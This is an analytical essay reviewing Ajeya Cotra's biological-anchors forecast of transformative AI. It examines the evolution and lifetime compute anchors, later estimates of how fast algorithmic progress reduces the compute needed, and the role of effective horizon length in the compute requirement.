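GPT-5, released in 2025, is much more capable than GPT-4, released in 2023, although Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training it used only about twice as much compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and from letting models reason at length before they reply.

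If Yudkowsky's prediction covers every system descended from GPT, it was wrong. His wording is narrower, and nobody has publicly run the experiment it describes, which would need a plain GPT with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Developers' turn to other methods doesn't confirm the prediction, because they would have done the same if plain scaling still worked but cost more.

Cotra's ceiling doesn't depend on the exact architecture. Reinforcement learning was well established by 2020, and DeepMind had used it to train AlphaStar. Reinforcement learning's success with language models supports her claim that researchers can combine existing methods into something better when they have the compute to try.

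The same history also supports Yudkowsky's view that developers would not follow the route whose compute Cotra estimated. He argued that even a small innovation could make her estimate wrong if it saved compute faster than she assumed. His example was the mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts for each input. He didn't expect the technique to succeed, but many large models now use it. Innovations like this make Cotra's estimate of the compute required too high, but it can still serve as an upper bound. That bound fails only if progress stalls before TAI, which the models built since 2021 have made less likely but not ruled out.

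### Why worms dominate the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor relies on a method that has worked at least once. Its total of 10⁴¹ FLOP depends on Cotra treating the average ancestor as a nematode. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her reasoning. The world's nematodes together perform about 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Seven billion people, at 10¹⁵ each, together perform 7 × 10²⁴, nearly as much. But there were far fewer people for most of human history, while Cotra thinks the number of very simple animals has probably stayed about the same.

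The result is hard to take seriously as an estimate of what TAI needs. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about two seconds of this ancestral activity. Ahuja and Schmidt remark that they would expect current AI to achieve about as much as the world's nematodes do in one second if they applied the anchor blindly. A commenter under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* argues more harshly that the theory completely fails to account for the success of deep learning.

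Neither complaint undermines the anchor as an upper bound, since counting irrelevant worms only raises the estimate. The bound could be too low only if Cotra left out something that evolution needed.

Ege Erdil checked for omissions by starting from the energy that reaches the Earth, as Ahuja and Schmidt describe. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and at a temperature of 3 kelvin this budget would pay for about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then reduces the figure for several reasons:

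- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures.
- Physical systems operate four or five orders of magnitude above the minimum energy.
- Evolution used only a small part of the energy, which removes another two or three orders of magnitude.
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, so each erasure costs 100 times more.

This leaves roughly 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. That total is ten thousand times Cotra's figure, but it covers far more than nervous systems.

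Ahuja and Schmidt try to tighten the bound by assuming the Earth converts energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body or brain does. They report upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, both slightly below Cotra's. These figures are hard to reproduce from their description. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Multiplying by a billion years of the Earth's energy gives 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, more than a million times either bound. To get below 10⁴¹, they would have to use a much lower figure for the brain or exclude nearly all the energy. Erdil's figure is safer to use as a ceiling.

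### The cost of a world to evolve in

Sempere argues that Cotra left out the compute needed to simulate the environment. A program that plays Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network, and a rerun of evolution would have to simulate whatever the animals see, eat and flee from. He doesn't know how detailed this world would need to be. The game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while simulating a planet with a realistic atmosphere could take more compute than any existing supercomputer can provide.

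Cotra had considered the computation needed to run a model's environment. In a passage that readers quote under the forum version of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, she notes that a model trained on text, images or video needs almost no computation for its environment, and that game-playing agents and their games use roughly similar amounts. She saw no reason for the computation used by environments to grow faster than that used by agents, so she added nothing for environments. One commenter replied that this omission is much harder to justify for evolution than for the other anchors. Another thought an evolutionary run might consist of fairly simple games played for an enormously long time.

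A third commenter calculated how detailed an environment the existing compute budget would allow. If the nervous systems use 10²⁵ FLOP per second, adding 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment still leaves the total at about 10²⁵. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so each square metre gets about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. A plot of ten metres by ten gets 10¹², about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. Dividing the environment's compute among only ten billion human-sized animals would give each about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings.

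The estimate rises if every worm needs a detailed world. The same compute budget, spread over 10²¹ nematodes, provides only a few thousand FLOP per second each. Giving each worm the compute of a modest graphics card would add about seven orders of magnitude, raising the total to around 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sempere also questioned the division into plots, since animals and objects have to cross the boundaries and the world has to stay consistent. He noted that many interacting agents would make the simulation harder to run in parallel, which could make it too slow even with enough compute.

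A blogger called meanderingmoose went further and estimated the compute needed to simulate every atom. He assumed one FLOP per second for each of the 10²⁸ atoms in each of 10¹⁰ people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and its surroundings. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think simulating an atom would take far more than one FLOP per second, but they also doubt that all those atoms mattered.

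They spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest environment that could produce intelligence and found no reliable way to identify it. They also noticed that a smaller world would hold fewer animals. Anyone who shrinks the world to save compute is therefore guessing what a less compute-intensive evolution might need, rather than measuring what evolution needed. This is a serious problem for the upper bound, which was appealing because it depended on something that had actually happened.

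How much the compute for simulating the environment matters depends on how people use the evolution anchor. The commenter who estimated that compute treated the anchor as a loose upper bound and put little probability on it. He said that adding six orders of magnitude would barely change the forecasts of people who used it as he did. Cotra gives the anchor 10% weight, so even if it were unaffordable, the chance of TAI by 2100 would fall by at most ten percentage points. Sempere was concerned about sceptics who accept that rerunning evolution would work but trust nothing else in the model. A few extra orders of magnitude could push their TAI forecasts back by decades or more.

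### Luck that observers cannot see

Even a complete count of evolution's computation might underestimate the compute needed to evolve intelligence, because Earth might have been lucky. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) points out that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however rare it is elsewhere. Our existence is therefore weak evidence that evolution produces intelligence easily.

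Suppose a run of evolution like the Earth's produces intelligent life once in a million tries. Only the planets where it succeeded would have anyone to observe the result. Engineers who repeated the Earth's run would need about a million attempts on average, which would take 10⁴⁷ FLOP. In general, the expected compute is 10⁴¹ FLOP divided by the chance that one run succeeds.

Erdil raised this problem for Cotra's model in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* and, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude. He used a model by Robin Hanson in which an expanding civilisation appears once in about 10²⁰ planets, after roughly six very unlikely evolutionary steps. The correction can be far smaller than 20 orders of magnitude because one long run, which can build on each step it completes, is much more likely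 to succeed than many short runs of the same total length. While success remains unlikely, the chance of completing n hard steps grows roughly as the nth power of the time available. To be 10²⁰ times more likely to succeed, a run has to be about 2,000 times longer if there are six steps, or about five million times longer if there are three, the low end of Hanson's range.

Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the hard steps come about 300 million years apart on average. Erdil argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence developed within the last 10 million years, roughly since our ancestors split from those of gorillas. A hard step would finish that quickly only about 3% of the time, so the step to general intelligence was probably not hard.

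The remaining possibility is that the luck came earlier, when nervous systems were simple. Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about this, because human observers could exist whether or not octopuses turned out clever. Shulman observes in slides that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. He gives three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such an ancestor, or the final step from ape, crow or octopus to human may be hard. The ancestor may also have had, by luck, a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Erdil's timing argument counts against a hard final step but doesn't exclude a lucky ancestor.

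The size of the correction also depends on how to reason from one's own existence, which is unsettled. The Self-Indication Assumption gives more weight to theories on which more observers like us exist, and so to the view that intelligence evolves easily. In a forum discussion of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, one participant objected that the assumption also makes it certain that infinitely many such observers exist, as long as that has a nonzero prior probability. Another replied that this was a reason to be careful with infinity, not a flaw in the assumption.

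Even without a correction for luck, the upper bound on compute is very high. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI* cites Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that matching evolution's computation would take more than a century of Moore's law. Cotra's figures imply a similar wait. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the computation would cost 10²⁴ dollars, and if prices halved every 2.5 years, it would take 100 years for falling prices alone to reduce that to a trillion dollars. She expects prices to fall by only six of the twelve orders of magnitude required, so better algorithms would have to cover the rest. Adding another six orders of magnitude of compute to account for luck or the environment would probably put the computation out of reach this century.

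### What a child's lifetime leaves out

The lifetime anchor is more likely to be too low. It starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by the age of 32, and GPT-4's training used about 20 times that much without producing TAI. This comparison is uncertain because estimates of the brain's computation in Carlsmith's report range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, which gives lifetime totals of 10²¹ to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the upper end, GPT-4's training used only a tiny fraction of a lifetime's computation.

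If Cotra's central figure for the brain is right, the most likely explanation is that a child's learning is only the last stage of a longer process. Evolution produced the brain's learning rules and tested them over an enormous number of earlier lives. Counting only one lifetime is like counting the final training run without the experiments that led to it. AI researchers have to run their own experiments, and so far they have not found a method that learns as much as a child does from so little experience.

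Children also influence what they experience. They can drop a cup to see what happens, while a model trained on recorded data learns only from what someone recorded. A commenter on Sempere's post observed that a dataset would need to be impractically large to include every response an environment might give. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this by letting a model act and learn from the results, but someone has to provide the environment.

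Cotra allowed for such differences when she raised the anchor's median to 10²⁸ FLOP. Passing the unadjusted 10²⁴ FLOP therefore refutes only the simple view that a lifetime's computation is enough with known methods. A method that needs only that much computation may still exist, since the brain appears to use one.

Whether any training run has passed the adjusted median depends on how one accounts for algorithmic progress since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released before GPT-5, used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the true figure is close to 10²⁶, it is about a hundred times below the median. But the median assumes 2020 methods, and if better algorithms have since cut the requirement a hundredfold, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has already reached it.

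Even a clear failure to build TAI with the lifetime anchor's median compute would not rule out the anchor, because half of its probability lies at higher values. If developers had passed 10²⁸ FLOP in effective compute and spent several years trying and failing to build TAI with it, and the other anchors lost no probability, Bayes' rule would reduce the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to about 2.6%. The overall median would hardly move.

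## How fast better algorithms cut the compute needed

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every two to three years, an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. Most later estimates range from twofold to twentyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

### The AlexNet figure and Cotra's adjustment

Cotra spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of her model. Astral Codex Ten quotes her as saying she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, measured how much compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. They retrained the later networks, mostly from public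 code, until each reached that accuracy, and counted the FLOP this took.

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the computation. Across the six networks that set successive records, the compute required halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7-fold a year. The 44-fold figure depends on some small choices. For example, AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy about two thirds of the way through training, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

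Cotra also looked at figures for older kinds of software, such as chess programs, where halving times ranged from 13 to 36 months. She then assumed a slower trend for two reasons. First, researchers could not work directly on a transformative model the way large groups had worked on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Second, reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model might require progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the figure the other way.

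Hernandez and Brown themselves gave reasons to do so, as they found faster progress on the other tasks they examined. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. The compute needed for Go fell eightfold in a year, and for the video game Dota it fell fivefold in two months, though in both cases a single research group did most of the work.

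They also pointed out that their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods, which might have needed vastly more to reach the same accuracy. They thought that progress of this kind, which makes a new capability possible, might reduce the compute needed by another factor of 100 or more. TAI would be a new capability, so a forecast of TAI most needs to include this kind of progress.

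Cotra's worry about benchmarks still has some merit. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI review, Anson Ho accepts that developers can tune models to do well on tests without making them as much better at real work. He makes only a slight allowance for this, because models carry some of what they learn over to new tasks. Epoch AI's forecasting tool, the *Direct approach interactive model*, represents Cotra's judgement as a separate, adjustable setting, the "domain transfer multiplier". The tool's baseline rate of algorithmic progress is 2.5-fold a year, from a statistical study of image recognition. This is faster than the AlexNet estimate, though both come from the field Cotra relied on.

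### Yudkowsky's backtests

Yudkowsky tested the assumed rate by applying it to the past. If algorithms become twice as efficient every two to three years, people should be able to match a recent system with older methods and a modest amount of extra compute. He drew two consequences:

- Researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with methods from before 2017 and about twice the compute.
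- They could have played Go at a professional level with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute that AlphaGo used in 2016.

More generally, Yudkowsky calculated that methods from 2006 should need about 50 times the compute to match anything deep learning had achieved by 2021. He thought this was plainly wrong, since in 2006 researchers were only just learning how to train networks with more than a few layers. In his dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character insists that its model fits the past very well, but Yudkowsky leaves the explanation blank because he can't predict what it would be.

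Experiments have since tested something close to the GPT-2 case. The transformer was introduced in 2017, so the best alternative among earlier methods would have been an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one word at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers on the same kind of text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The fitted curves imply a factor of about 77 at the amount of compute used in 2017 training runs. Part of that gap comes from later refinements that GPT-2 lacked, but by their reconstruction those account for no more than about a factor of 2.6.

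*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a statistical study, estimates a smaller gain from the transformer, about sevenfold, with a plausible range of 3.3 to 46. Even the bottom of that range is more than Yudkowsky's factor of two, so he was right that Cotra's rate fails this test.

Nobody has run the Go test, but Hernandez and Brown offer a guess that supports him. They thought that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken at least 1,000 times more compute. At Cotra's rate, three years of progress should only cut the compute needed by about half.

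Cotra has a partial answer, because her halving time describes only steady improvement, which she distinguished from breakthroughs that make an impossible training run feasible. The rise of deep learning between 2006 and AlphaGo was arguably such a breakthrough. But a forecast that runs to 2050 has to allow for breakthroughs somewhere. The backtests also don't rule out a steady rate faster than hers. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, matching GPT-2 with methods two years older would take nine times the compute, which is within the range for the transformer's gain. Matching AlphaGo with methods ten years older would take about 59,000 times the compute.

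### Why the answer depends on the target

In the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue, Mark Xu defended using a smooth rate, arguing that new algorithms mainly extend the range of compute over which performance keeps improving. He guessed, for example, that with little compute, AlphaGo's methods might give only a tenfold advantage over the search methods of older game programs. He proposed treating one FLOP in a later year as equivalent to N FLOP spent on 2020 methods, with N rising smoothly over time.

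Vanessa Kosoy asked what N, the exchange rate between better algorithms and more compute, could mean. If the performance of 2020 algorithms stops improving beyond some scale, no realistic amount of compute would let them match a later algorithm, and N has no sensible value. Kokotajlo replied that 2020 methods would probably reach TAI with 10³⁵ FLOP. If he is right, N does have a value for that target, but it depends on an estimate of what those methods could do at a scale nobody has tried.

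In Christiano's chess comparison, the saving from better software depends heavily on the standard of play chosen. At the 1995 standard, better software cut the computation needed 50-fold over about 20 years. That is a halving every three and a half years, slower than Cotra assumed. At the 2015 standard, which the old programs basically can't reach, the saving is almost unlimited. Christiano chose a modern program without a neural network so that he could compare only the computation used during play, whereas Cotra's rate is for the computation used in training.

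Charlie Steiner suggested a formula for the pattern. Leaving out constants, he wrote a chess program's strength as

strength = log(log(compute)) + time

where the second term stands for better software. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) is proportional to time, and strength rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The hardware term, 1/t, shrinks as the years pass and the software term doesn't, so hardware dominates early and software later. Steiner said he was guessing at the shape of the curve and that other tasks would probably behave differently.

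Shulman objected that new algorithms also do badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software work consists of adapting to larger computers. Steiner replied that the modern chess program Stockfish beats old programs when given equal resources, except on computers so old that they don't have enough memory to load it.

As with chess, the estimate from AlexNet depends on the performance threshold chosen. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy threshold makes algorithmic gains look small, because early models can reach it with a little more compute, while a hard one makes algorithms seem to explain almost all the progress. Alexander gives this as the reason for Cotra's error, since matching AlexNet was an easy task and advancing the frontier of AI is a hard one. That can't be the whole explanation, because when Hernandez and Brown set a harder target on the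 same image test, the halving time was 17 months, almost the same as for matching AlexNet.

### Gains that grow with scale

A single invention can also produce a reduction in compute that grows as performance rises. Suppose an old method and a new one both reach the starting level of performance with 10¹⁶ FLOP, but each step up takes 1,000 times more compute with the old method and only 100 times more with the new one. The new method then needs 10 times less compute than the old one after one step and 100 times less after two.

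| Target | Old method, FLOP | New method, FLOP | Gain from the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ | None |
| One step up | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁸ | 10 |
| Two steps up | 10²² | 10²⁰ | 100 |
| Three steps up | 10²⁵ | 10²² | 1,000 |

A company that adopts the new method and then increases its compute a hundredfold every three years moves down one row each time. Someone who compares its models with the old method will see tenfold algorithmic progress every three years, even though nobody has invented anything since the new method.

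Gundlach and colleagues think much of the measured progress in language models is of this kind. They removed modern refinements from a small transformer one at a time and found that most had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the refinements and the change from LSTM to transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold. After adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold over roughly the same period.

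The gap narrows a great deal at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the size of 2023 training runs, about 10²² FLOP, and got a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year. Two changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute increases. Moving from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Training on more data relative to a model's size, as DeepMind recommended in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, gave a further 3.7-fold.

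They also show that the rate depends heavily on which older model is used for comparison. If developers add a mixture of experts to a transformer and keep increasing compute as they have in the past, the efficiency of their models grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but has no yearly growth relative to an ordinary transformer because it stays twice as high.

The weak point is the extrapolation from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to a conclusion about 10²² FLOP, a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Better settings for the LSTM might also narrow the difference in performance. Scale can't explain everything either, because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, as Epoch AI observes.

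### What later studies measured

Other researchers estimate the rate from published results instead of running experiments. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored on how well they predict the next word in standard texts. It fitted a formula in which error falls as a model's parameters and training data grow, and each parameter and word of data becomes more effective every year. In the best fit, the compute needed halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. That is roughly a threefold reduction each year. The total of 22,000 comes from extending this trend over nine years, though no pair of models in the data shows a gain even half that large.

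Ho has since described a serious objection to this result from the economist Parker Whitfill. The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. If the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the fit can attribute the effect of one to the other, and the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used broader tests of ability. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then wrote capability as

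C = k × log(F) + b

where F is training FLOP, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Their averages, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about six.

This figure depends heavily on k, and the only data available for estimating k came from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The first two generations give rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, and the third gives twentyfold. Including statistical error, the range is from no progress to 50-fold a year.

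The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far. A weighted average of the lines gives about a 60-fold cut in the compute needed each year, and the median line gives 16-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

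"Catch-up" in the title means the fall in the compute needed to reach a level some model has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation can't help anyone reach a level for the first time, so a catch-up rate probably overstates how fast the compute needed for the first transformative model is falling. A few models can also distort the trend lines. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute, which would imply a yearly gain of more than 200 million-fold if the trend continued.

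*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, collects three estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed three- to fourfold a year: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a threefold rate derived from the falling prices of open models. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the third is based on prices rather than training compute.

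Epoch AI offers a simpler check, which compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. Ho's best guess is higher, at a factor of ten, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, because he includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text. He admits that his number might change from day to day. He also doubts that algorithms alone have improved so fast, because tenfold a year would mean a millionfold gain in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not that different. He suspects that much of the gain came from better training data.

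### Six years at each rate

Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly:

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 86 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 729 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 47,000 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1 million |

Over six years, the gap between improving 1.3-fold a year and threefold a year grows to a factor of about 150. Cotra's decision to slow the AlexNet trend explains only about 30% of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Had she used the trend unchanged, she would have expected a 23-fold gain over six years, still far below the 729-fold gain from improving threefold a year, so her choice of source mattered more than her adjustment.

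None of these studies measures exactly what her model needs, which is the gain over 2020 methods on a task nobody has yet achieved. The transformer was already standard by 2020, so its 352-fold advantage over the LSTM doesn't count. A rough total for the years since then includes the 3.7-fold gain that followed Chinchilla and at most 2.6-fold from smaller refinements. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate of about tenfold for models that reason before they answer, and put the gain from better data at up to threefold. Multiplying these gives about 290-fold, or 3.1-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. That is probably too high for the gains it includes, since combined gains tend to be smaller than their product, but it also leaves out other improvements made since 2023. On this estimate, threefold a year looks reasonable and 1.3-fold looks much too slow.

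If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, effective compute grows tenfold in about 1.3 years instead of 2.6, given Cotra's later trends in prices and spending. In the three-anchor mixture, that change moved the median from 2043 to 2034.

The faster rate may not last that long. Cotra treats algorithmic progress as a separate trend that continues regardless of spending. But if the largest gains appear only as training runs grow, algorithmic progress will slow when spending growth does. In her model, spending growth slows once a single run costs 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

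## Effective horizon length and the objections to it

Algorithmic progress determines how fast the compute requirement falls. The initial requirement depends mostly on the effective horizon length, the input Cotra was least sure of. Critics dispute her reasons for considering long horizons, and some doubt that anyone can estimate the horizon length at all.

### Why waiting for feedback costs compute

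Training compares each word a language model predicts with the actual next word and uses the difference to adjust the model's parameters, so the model gets feedback on every word. A system learning to run a company might raise prices and get no feedback for months on whether that helped, so it would have to process months of experience to learn from that one decision.

In the definition that AI Futures Project quotes from Cotra's report, the horizon grows not only when feedback is delayed but also when it is sparse or misleading, when chance affects the outcome, and when the situations that matter most are rare. A model learning a card game may get the result of each hand within a minute, but if luck decides most hands, it has to play many of them before the results show whether a change of strategy helped.

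In Cotra's formula, the size of the network determines how many samples training requires, and the horizon determines how long each sample lasts. For a round figure of 10¹³ samples, a one-second horizon means about 300,000 years of experience, and a one-year horizon means ten trillion years. The network performs the same number of FLOP in every subjective second, so training compute rises in proportion to the horizon.

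Cotra's short, medium and long horizon bands run from one second, close to the shortest horizons in existing training, to 32 years, longer than our ancestors took to grow up and have children. She divided this range "somewhat arbitrarily" into bands of three orders of magnitude each. Within a band, she spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude, so a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100.

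Two other measures have confusingly similar names. The time horizon reported by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, is the length of the tasks that a trained AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. It does not directly measure how often the AI received feedback in training. Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan use "effective horizon" to mean roughly how many steps ahead a simple planner must search to find a good action.

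### What a year-long horizon does to the date

Moving from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon multiplies the compute requirement by about 3 × 10⁷, or 7.5 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it takes about 13.5 years to make up the difference. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 7.3 years.

In his 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that a forecast like Cotra's has to cross about twelve orders of magnitude, and that differences between the horizon anchors don't "register much on that level". But a difference of 7.5 orders of magnitude is more than half of twelve. His claim is more reasonable for neighbouring bands, whose midpoints are three orders of magnitude apart in horizon length. That difference delays the forecast date by 5.4 years at the slower growth rate and 2.9 years at the faster one.

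Alexander's earlier experiment also counts against him. In his 2022 review for Astral Codex Ten, he reran Cotra's spreadsheet with several changes, including a spending ceiling ten times lower. Four of the six anchors gave dates between 2030 and 2070, but the long-horizon anchor gave only a 40% chance of TAI by 2100. Each further order of magnitude of compute takes much longer once spending and technology approach their limits.

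He is right that horizons matter less when growth is fast. But he puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a seven-year difference is a large part of that range.

### The case for long feedback

Cotra's reason for considering long horizons starts from how quickly people learn. A professional StarCraft player trains for a few years, while AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. Cotra thinks a single transformative model would have to learn about as efficiently as a person, because a substitute for any human worker must pick up new skills on the job and an automated scientist must absorb ideas missing from its training data.

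She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning method by hand, since gradient descent had been around for decades without becoming much more data-efficient. She expected them to need meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model that has its own better way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar. Over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years, it selected brains that learned well. It might therefore also take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

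Such training could put many copies of a model in a simulated world, where they compete and cooperate for several subjective years before receiving a final score. It could also let the model spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel and have a person judge the result. Either way, the model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person, or the training would take too long.

Cotra calls the comparison with generations a "naive" default. Its weakness is that engineers can measure some abilities directly, without waiting a generation. Natural selection takes that long because it acts only through survival and reproduction. An engineer who wants to know whether a model learns games quickly can give it a new game and check its score after an hour, the horizon Cotra herself assumed for her game-learning example. The case for a year-long horizon is stronger for abilities whose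 value can be judged only over years, such as choosing a good line of research.

People can acquire even these abilities from very few examples. An entrepreneur may run two or three companies in a lifetime, whereas the formula with a one-year horizon calls for ten trillion year-long samples. This comparison isn't enough to reject the formula because, as with the lifetime anchor, a person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped for learning. Human learning shows that a good learner needs few examples to acquire long-horizon skills, but not how much long-horizon experience it takes to produce that learner.

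GPT-3 had already shown that predicting the next word can produce some ability to learn. After training, it could pick up many language tasks from a few examples in its prompt. In 2020, Cotra found this impressive but limited, because a person could do most of these tasks in under a minute without learning anything new.

### How far short training transfers

The most important objection is that a model can learn most of what it needs from short tasks and then need only a little training on long ones. Cotra had heard this view while writing her report. Its holders argue that predicting what comes next teaches a model useful concepts, which modest further training (fine-tuning) adapts to almost any task. The opposing view is that perhaps 1% or 10% of the training data must still cover long-horizon behaviour, especially the ability to learn complex skills over months or years.

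Even 1% would be very expensive. The table assumes that some samples last a year and all the others last one second.

| Share of samples lasting a year | Average horizon | Orders of magnitude added | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 30 million | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 53 minutes | 3.5 | 6.3 years | 3.4 years |
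| 1 in 100 | 3.7 days | 5.5 | 9.9 years | 5.3 years |
| All | 1 year | 7.5 | 13.5 years | 7.3 years |

If one in 30 million of 10¹³ training samples were a year-long project, there would be about 300,000 such projects. They would use about as much compute as all the one-second samples together, doubling the total. Fine-tuning takes relatively little compute if a pretrained model needs fewer long projects than that, but uses most of the compute if it needs many more. No company could collect 300,000 such projects from its own operations, so even fine-tuning that takes little compute might depend on simulation.

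Cotra also describes a compromise in which transfer is partial. It uses ten timescales from one second to 10⁹ seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A fraction q of the samples goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on, and the longest gets whatever is left. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8, about 25 days if q is 0.5, and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. A forecaster who cannot measure q can therefore get an answer in any of Cotra's three bands.

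One reason to expect a short average is that long-horizon behaviour may be simple. Cotra imagines a robot that must learn to control a complicated body and then discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. Learning to walk is hard but gives feedback at every step, while "keep going left" takes a long time to test but is easy to represent. If N parameters handle the walking and M handle the choice of direction, the effective horizon might be

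(N × 1 + M × 10⁴) / (N + M)

With a million parameters for walking and ten for direction, the effective horizon is 1.1 steps. OpenAI's program for the game Dota may be a real example. A game lasts about 20 minutes, but the program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

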